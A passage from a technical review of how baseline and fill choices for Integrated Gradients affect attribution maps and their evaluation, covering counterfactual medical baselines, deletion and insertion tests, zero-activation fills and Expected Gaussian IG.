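| IG2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual, VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The best counterfactual baseline beat the best conventional one by a statistically significant margin on all three data sets. The gain was largest for manometry, where disease often appears as missing pressure. On the chest X-rays, the counterfactual baseline was only two percentage points better than blurring. Even the best baselines left 60% to 85% of the attribution outside the outline.

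The comparisons with latent IG and Guided IG are weaker than they look. The latent IG test used a straight line between two decoded images, so it measured how much explaining a reconstruction hurts the results, not the effect of the latent path. Guided IG scored the same as the black baseline on every measure, which suggests that its adaptive path had no effect in this set-up. IG2 did far worse here than in its own paper, which would make sense if its search produces unrealistic images.

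Healthy images from other patients did worse as baselines because they differ from the scan in more than the disease. Suppose a classifier's logit is 2t + h, where t measures the tumour and h the size of the head, and the patient has t = 1 and h = 3. If the baseline is a healthy person with t = 0 and h = 1, the tumour and the head size each get a score of 2. If the baseline is the same patient without the tumour, the tumour still gets 2, but the head size gets 0. Averaging over many healthy people only helps when the patient's head is close to the average size. On the brain scans, even a black image did better than the healthy images, probably because the tumours were mostly bright.

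The generated images also had flaws. The researchers used the classifier's internal features to measure the distance between groups of images. For brain scans, the distance from real healthy images was 1,240 for the diseased scans, 814 for the diffusion versions and 291 for the VAE versions. For chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 348 for the diffusion versions and 388 for the VAE versions. This measure favours the VAE because its search optimises against the same classifier.

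IG made up for some of these flaws because it gives little weight to errors that don't affect the classifier's output. When the healthy version was simply subtracted from the scan, 87% to 97% of the total difference lay outside the outline, because small errors all over the image add up.

An outline, however, shows where the disease is, not which pixels the classifier used. The generators changed pixels inside the outline 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as those outside, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ favours high scores inside it. The researchers also ran deletion tests, which they checked by taking the map from the black baseline and removing the scores outside the outline. This map did not do consistently well on any data set, so they set the tests aside. Either the replacement pixels had disrupted the classifier's predictions, or the classifier was using information outside the outline. If it was,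 a map confined to the outline would be a poor explanation of its decisions.

### The husky objection

A generator that produces realistic baselines can leave in place the feature that decides the classifier's output. The standard example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

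Suppose a generator removes the wolf from a photograph and paints snow where it stood, and the classifier still labels the image "wolf". The original snow is the same in both images, so IG gives it a score of zero, and the user never learns that the classifier relies on it. *Back to the Baseline* raises this objection to attribution tests that fill in deleted pixels with generative models, and adds that painting over the animal creates even more snow. It concludes that replacement values should not depend on the image. That makes sense for a test meant to remove all information, but a counterfactual baseline has to keep whatever the two images should have in common.

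The reply is that the snowy field isn't a valid counterfactual because the classifier still outputs "wolf". A search that continues until the output changes has to change the snow. This holds only if the search uses the classifier being explained. Shih and colleagues trained one GAN with that classifier and a second with its own classifier. The two produced similar-looking baselines. When the researchers replaced the explained classifier's weights with random numbers, the baselines and attribution maps changed for the first GAN but hardly changed for the second.

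The Munich diffusion model doesn't have this safeguard. It removes whatever correlated with the disease label in its training images, which may not include what the classifier used. Users can at least run the classifier on the baseline and reject the baseline if the score is still high.

A change of class also doesn't guarantee that every important feature has changed. Suppose the wolf score is 0.6a + 0.4s, where a stands for the animal and s for the snow, and the classifier outputs "wolf" when the score is above 0.5. Removing only the animal lowers the score from 1 to 0.4 and changes the class, so the baseline can keep the snow, which then gets no attribution. A score near zero would require removing both. But the more strongly a search optimizes against the classifier, the more likely it is to find an adversarial image.

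### Generator bias and tasks without a normal state

Generators also have biases from their own training. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used a network trained to fill gaps in pictures. The network replaced birds with believable background, but its results were unrealistic when it filled in the background around a bird. Similarly, a generator trained on one hospital's scans could alter a harmless feature because it is rare there, and that feature will receive attribution if the classifier responds to it.

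Counterfactual baselines suit medicine because "healthy" is a natural alternative to "diseased". A photograph of an elephant has no such natural alternative. The baseline could show a rhinoceros or an empty savannah, and each would give different attributions. With GANMEX, the user chooses the class, and Shih and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to explain why the network predicted "elephant" over all the other classes together.

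## How baselines are tested against one another

For a photograph of an elephant, a user could compute attributions using a black image, a blurred copy, a hundred training images, an unlearned copy or an empty savannah as the baseline. The user then needs a way to tell which result describes the network correctly. The obvious way is to check which attribution map highlights the elephant.

### Why looking at the maps misleads

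*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses altered handwritten digits to show what can go wrong. Every image has a patch in its top left corner whose brightness gives away the digit. For the digit y, the brightness is 255 × y/9, so the patch is black for a 0, white for a 9 and grey for the other digits. A network trained on these images classified more than 99% of them correctly.

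The article compares two maps for this network. One comes from an edge detector, which traces the outline of the digit without using the network. The other comes from expected gradients and highlights the patch. Removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on it, so the expected gradients map was the correct one, even though most people would prefer the outline because people recognise digits by their shape.

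Even the correct answer depends on the baseline here, since a black baseline would hide the patch in every image of a 0.

Another popular check compares the maps of a trained network with those of a network with random weights. If they look the same, the maps may reflect only the image and not the network. The article gives a counterexample to this check too. It scatters noise over each digit, with the strength of the noise encoding the label. The maps from expected gradients then look alike for a random network and for one with over 99% accuracy, although the trained network uses the noise.

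In these examples, somebody planted the clue, so they knew where to look. Nobody knows which pixels the network uses in ordinary photographs, so researchers usually compare baselines by altering the image and observing how the network's output changes.

### How deletion and insertion work

The usual tests are deletion and insertion, from the earlier comparisons. Deletion replaces the pixels in order of attribution until none of the original image is left. Insertion starts from that fully replaced image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good attribution scores low on deletion and high on insertion.

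Let $u_1, \dots, u_d$ be the pixels from highest to lowest attribution, and let $\Pi(x, S)$ be the image x with the pixels in the set S replaced. Then

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \{u_1, \dots, u_k\})\big), \qquad \mathrm{Insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \{u_{k+1}, \dots, u_d\})\big).$$

In practice, researchers replace the pixels in groups and average the outputs, so the test scores lie between 0 and 1 if f is a probability. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so rescaling the attributions without changing their order doesn't affect the scores. For text, Sarpong and Commey list two similar measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain.

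Both tests need a replacement value, or fill, for the removed pixels. The fill serves the same purpose as the attribution method's baseline, which is to represent a missing pixel, and the candidates are the same: black, the mean colour, a blur or noise. Anyone who uses deletion to choose a baseline must therefore first make the same kind of choice for the fill.

### The 2020 comparison

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* includes an early comparison of this kind, on 1,000 photographs that an Inception V4 network had classified correctly. Removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the logit fastest when the baseline was uniform noise or the training data. A blurred baseline did equally well when the removed pixels were also replaced with a blur. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would do better still if the removed pixels were replaced with noise,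 but does not test it.

A second test masked a box of the image around the centre of mass of each attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, and the centre of mass of a random map is there too.

The article cautions that it used 500 samples for every method, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a distribution does, and that it chose the widths of the blur and the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily.

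### A linear model with two different winners

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved that the fill can determine which method scores best even for a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. If the fill is zero, removing pixel i lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so any method that ranks the pixels by $w_i x_i$ gets the best (lowest) possible deletion score. Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline both rank them this way. So do two methods that don't use gradients, occlusion, which blanks out one pixel at a time, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks.

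Picard and colleagues' second fill adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to the pixel's own value. The expected change in the output is then $w_i/2$, whatever the pixel's original value, so the best pixel order depends only on the weights. They identify plain gradients and SmoothGrad as the best methods for this fill, and prove that methods optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion.

The second proof has a sign error. It puts the largest weights first, but adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so putting the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. The general point still holds, because the ideal order depends on the pixel values under only one of the two fills.

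The zero-fill argument works for any fixed fill c. Each removal then lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, and the deletion score is

$$d\, f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, w_{u_j}\big(x_{u_j} - c_{u_j}\big).$$

The first pixel in the order has the largest multiplier, d, so the score is lowest when the pixels with the largest $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ come first. For a linear model, $w_i(x_i - c_i)$ is the IG attribution with c as the baseline, so the best baseline according to a deletion test is whichever one the researcher used as the fill.

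Suppose a model computes $f = 4x_1 + 2x_2$ from two pixels, with input (0.6, 0.9). A black baseline of 0 gives attributions of 2.4 and 1.8, so the first pixel ranks higher. A mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.8, so the second ranks higher.

| Fill | Deletion score, IG from black | Deletion score, IG from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| Black | **1.8** | 2.4 |
| Mid-grey | 6.8 | **6.4** |

Each baseline beats the others when the test uses that baseline as the fill for removed pixels (in bold). The result doesn't hold exactly for deep networks, because their gradients vary with the input. But IG always multiplies the average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, and the test always changes pixels by their difference from the fill.

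### Rankings under eleven fills

To see what happens in real networks, Picard and colleagues ran deletion tests on a ResNet-50 with more than 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried eleven fills:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, the mean or median of the data set, and the mean of the image itself;
- noise, either uniform or Gaussian;
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area;
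- the image with the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies scrambled.

The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another. The results for a vision transformer, tested with nine fills, were just as unstable. A researcher could probably make a preferred method rank first by choosing the right fill from among the respectable ones.

Insertion looked much better at first. In a test of 14,000 explanations on the ResNet-50, the ranking of the methods stayed fairly stable across all eleven fills. The ranking was somewhat less stable on the transformer.

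Picard and colleagues suspected that this stability had a drawback, and measured how unusual the altered images were. They used the network's internal features to compute the distance from each image to the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were off-distribution. For deletion, 80% of the score accumulated in fewer steps, on images that were still mostly like the training data. The results differ because deletion starts with a real photograph, whereas insertion starts with only fill. The methods that do best at insertion are those that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps. That may reward the same methods whatever the fill, but it is different from finding the pixels that decided the original prediction.

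Others had hoped that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would stop the ranking of attribution methods from changing with the fill. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the ranking still changed. They think the earlier, more encouraging results came from using fills that remove little information.

The baseline can matter as much as the method in such a test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new path for IG and tests it on 500 photographs with a ResNet-18, reporting the difference between the two scores (higher is better). With a zero baseline, the new path scored 0.345 and ordinary IG 0.156. With a blurred baseline, the scores were 0.314 and 0.304. The paper reasonably counts its method's smaller variation across baselines as a strength. But most of the method's lead over ordinary IG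 disappears with the blurred baseline, and with a mean-coloured baseline Guided IG scores slightly higher than both.

### Removing information without leaving the data

Picard and colleagues judge a fill by whether it removes information and keeps the image on-distribution. They measure information removal by how far the network's logits shrink as the fill spreads. None of the existing fills did both. The fills that removed the most information also pushed the image away from the training data fastest, while the gentler ones left the object recognisable.

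When Picard and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 images made entirely of fill, it confidently predicted some class for most of them. Its logits should have been almost equal, since such images ought to leave the network with nothing to predict.

A generative model can replace the deleted pixels with realistic content, but apart from the husky objection, this can also hide differences between attribution methods. In one example, one method marks pixels at random and another marks them in a structured way. The generator restores the same content in both cases, so both methods get the same deletion score.

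Researchers can avoid filling in removed patches by dropping them from a transformer's input, as Jain and colleagues did. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, compares this with three ordinary fills. Ordinary fills can be extreme; the study's "black" and "white" are −10 and 10 after standardisation, both outside the range of values in the test scans.

### An image with zero activations

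Picard and colleagues' own solution is a fill made for the network under test. They look for an image that produces zeros throughout the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. The search starts from the fact that any picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (which determines where its crests lie). It fixes the strengths r at their averages over the data set, so that the result has roughly the texture of a photograph, and changes only the phases φ:

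$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the waves back into pixels, and h is the network up to the penultimate layer. If the search succeeds, the last layer receives only zeros and the logits equal its bias terms. The resulting image doesn't depend on the photograph being explained, so it can't preserve the snow behind a husky. The images for nine ImageNet models look very different from one another, which supports the claim that what counts as an empty picture depends on the network.

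This fill removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data. However, the comparison favours it because the search directly affects both quantities being measured. The search drives the penultimate activations to zero, which also makes the logits small, and information removal is measured by how small the logits are. Picard and colleagues point out that, by their measure, an image with zero activations can't be farther from the training data than the size of the smallest feature vector of any training example.

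There are other limits:

- The search may not find the best image, because the problem has many local solutions. Picard and colleagues acknowledge this.
- Zero activations mean "no features detected" only if activations can't be negative, as in a ResNet. In a typical vision transformer they can be, and the network also rescales them, so an image with all zeros may not exist.
- The whole image produces zero activations, but a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph. Nothing guarantees that the pieces are neutral there, any more than black patches are.
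- Two networks get two different fills, which makes their deletion scores hard to compare.

A smaller distance from the training data also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct. To prove that, researchers would need a case where they know the right attributions, such as the planted patch in the digit images.

### Separating the baseline from the path

Most new methods change the baseline and the path at once, so a better score can't show which change helped. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, took the two apart. They write any path from a baseline x′ to an input x as a straight line plus a detour:

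$$\gamma(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_0 = \xi_1 = 0 .$$

The baseline determines the total to be explained, f(x) − f(x′). The detour ξ only moves credit between pixels, as bending the path did for $x_1x_2$. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, the attributions still depend on the baseline but not on the detour.

Their targets were methods that use an image generator to build the path. Such a generator learns to turn noise into photographs, and it can also run in reverse, turning a photograph back into noise. That noise becomes the baseline, and the images in between become the path. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* argues for this approach using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Kavak and Wachinger prove that if the cost is the squared distance, the optimal route between each baseline and its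 photograph is a straight line. The theory can then justify which noise image goes with which photograph, but not a curved path between them.

They tested this with two generators, a flow-matching model called PixelDiT and an older diffusion model from OpenAI. There were three sets of photographs (1,000 from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers) and two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a transformer called PVT-v2-B2, which makes six settings. Four comparisons each changed part of the method:

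1. They replaced the generated path with a straight line, keeping each photograph's own noise baseline.
2. They kept the straight line but shuffled the noise baselines, so that each photograph got one that belonged to another.
3. They compared the full generated method with a straight line from ordinary Gaussian noise, which needs no generator.
4. They averaged straight lines from 16 different noise baselines, and compared the result with an average over 16 randomised paths from a single noise baseline.

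The table counts the results of 48 statistical tests for each row, covering up to nine measures in each setting.

| Comparison | Generator | First better | No difference detected | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or generated path | PixelDiT | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Straight line or generated path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
| Shuffled or own baseline | PixelDiT | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| Shuffled or own baseline | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
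| Plain noise or full generated method | PixelDiT | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Plain noise or full generated method | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| 16 baselines or 16 paths | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The evidence against curved paths is strong for the diffusion model and weaker for PixelDiT, where the generated path won slightly more tests than the straight line. Pairing each photograph with its own baseline did worse than expected. Shuffling the baselines among the photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 cases (six settings with each generator), though only by about 0.01 on average. This may be because the noise recovered from a photograph keeps a faint trace of it, which noise from another photograph doesn't have.

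This is evidence against matching noise to a photograph. It has little bearing on realistic counterfactuals, where the match is the same head in the same position, and Kavak and Wachinger accept that generators may be worthwhile for producing those.

They also found that one of the rival methods, DiffIG, trains its path to do well on the difference between insertion and deletion, which is also how it is evaluated. With this guidance switched off, the method still reached 96% to 99% of the best score, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging over many paths. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on smoothed versions of the deletion and insertion tests. A high score on a test that a method was trained for is weak evidence that its attributions are right, particularly when another fill could have produced a different ranking.

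### Expected Gaussian IG

The winner of the fourth comparison is Kavak and Wachinger's own proposal, Expected Gaussian IG. With pixel values scaled from −1 (black) to 1 (white), it draws every value of the baseline from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and cuts off whatever falls outside the range. It then averages ordinary IG over M such baselines:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x'^{(m)}\big), \qquad x'^{(m)} = \mathrm{clip}\big(Z^{(m)}, -1, 1\big), \quad Z^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

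About 32% of the values end up at one of the two extremes. The noise is centred on mid-grey and does not depend on the photograph. The Gaussian baseline described earlier instead adds noise to the photograph itself, which makes linear effects cancel.

Kavak and Wachinger included it and the other methods in a comparison of 15. The correlation in the table below resembles MuFidelity from the UNI experiments, except that a random 5% of the pixel values are replaced and the correlation keeps its sign. The pointing game here counts hits on the object. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class chosen at random, and should be low.

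| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation | Pointing game | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.820 | 0.612 |
| Blur-IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.840 | 0.530 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.774 | 0.478 |
| Generated path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
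| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| 16 paths from one Gaussian baseline | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
| Expected Gaussian IG, 16 baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Expected Gaussian IG ranked first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. The gains over a black baseline are large and appear in all six settings. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, for example, the deletion score fell from 0.123 to 0.040 and the insertion score rose from 0.126 to 0.271. The correlation of 0.207 is weak, though by far the best in the table.

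The comparison also shows why the pointing game isn't a sufficient test on its own. Guided backpropagation hit the object in 84% of images, better than most versions of IG, but its maps for the right class and a random class had a similarity of 0.98. It was outlining whatever object was there, much like the edge detector on the digits.

Part of the lead comes from extra computation. The method uses 16 baselines with 100 steps each, about 16 times the nominal gradient budget for most of the others. A single Gaussian baseline stays within that budget. It does better than expected gradients on deletion and the pointing game, but worse on insertion and class similarity.

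### The fill in Kavak and Wachinger's tests

In all five of their tests that remove pixels, Kavak and Wachinger replace the removed pixels with the mean colour of the training data. They chose this colour so that it wouldn't coincide with the black baseline of ordinary IG, but it nearly coincides with the centre of their own baseline, which is Gaussian noise. On the scale from −1 to 1, black is at −1 and the noise is centred on 0, while the mean colour of ImageNet is about −0.03 for red, −0.09 for green and −0.19 for blue.

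For a linear model, filling removed pixels with the mean colour would almost guarantee Expected Gaussian IG's advantage. With pixels scaled so that black is $-1$, the ideal ranking for this fill is $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, where the mean colour $c_i$ is close to 0. Expected Gaussian IG, averaged over many draws, gives nearly the same ranking, $w_i x_i$, while a black baseline gives $w_i(x_i + 1)$. The appendix specifies the mean-colour fill for every removal test, so the size of the advantage under a black, blurred or noisy fill is unknown.

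Several results suggest that the fill doesn't fully explain the differences between methods. The pointing game and the class-similarity measure involve no fill, and Expected Gaussian IG did best on both. Expected gradients uses training images as baselines, and their average colour is the fill. If only matching the fill mattered, expected gradients should have beaten a single draw of Gaussian noise on deletion, but it did worse (0.174 against 0.127). The fourth comparison is also fairly safe, because both sides draw their baselines from the same noise, as are the first two, because the straight lines and the generated paths start from the same pool of noise images. The problem mainly affects the comparison with black-baseline methods, which has the most striking numbers.

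The 15 methods don't include IG from a single mid-grey image, a useful control that would show how much of the improvement comes from no longer starting at black and how much from the noise. In the spectral IG paper, replacing the zero image with the mean colour raised IG's score from 0.156 to 0.272, which hints that the effect of no longer starting at black could be large.

The comparison also leaves out the searched baselines discussed in earlier sections (unlearned, neutral and minimum-confidence), so it doesn't show whether Expected Gaussian IG is better than them. UNI's published insertion scores can't settle this, because they come from tests that used other networks and possibly a quite different starting image.

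### Scoring by attribution error

Because removal tests have so many problems, Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose doing without them. They object that removing a feature ignores how features work together. A child wouldn't exist without the father, so a removal test gives him all the credit, even though the child wouldn't exist without the mother either. Cui and Fan also reject comparisons with the regions that people consider important, because a poor match could be due to the network rather than the attribution method.

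Their alternative, the attribution error, measures quality by the completeness gap, which was previously used to check the number of steps. Cui and Fan applied it to DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, using 1,194 images. They ran IG on the network's internal features and compared it with ODAM, which multiplies those features by a single gradient. For class probabilities, the error was 0.98 for ODAM, 0.27 for IG on features from an early part of the network and 0.03 for IG on later features. The later features are closer to the output, and Cui and Fan argue that the function between them and the output bends less, so the same number of steps gives a more accurate sum.

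An error of 0.98 in a probability is serious, and the measure is good at exposing methods whose scores have no meaningful sum. It also needs no fill. But it can't help anyone choose a baseline, because methods that satisfy completeness pass such a test trivially, as Sarpong and Commey note, and IG satisfies completeness for every baseline. The remaining step error is smallest when the baseline equals the input, but every attribution is then zero and the result explains nothing.

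Cui and Fan concede that, strictly speaking, methods with different baselines can't be compared by their errors. They recommend an all-zero image because, they argue, people and networks both read an image through its pixel values, for which zero is the implicit starting point. The attribution error doesn't test that argument. In the two-pixel example, IG from black and IG from mid-grey rank the pixels in opposite orders, yet both have an error of zero. A method that assigned the entire difference to one randomly chosen pixel would also have an error of zero.
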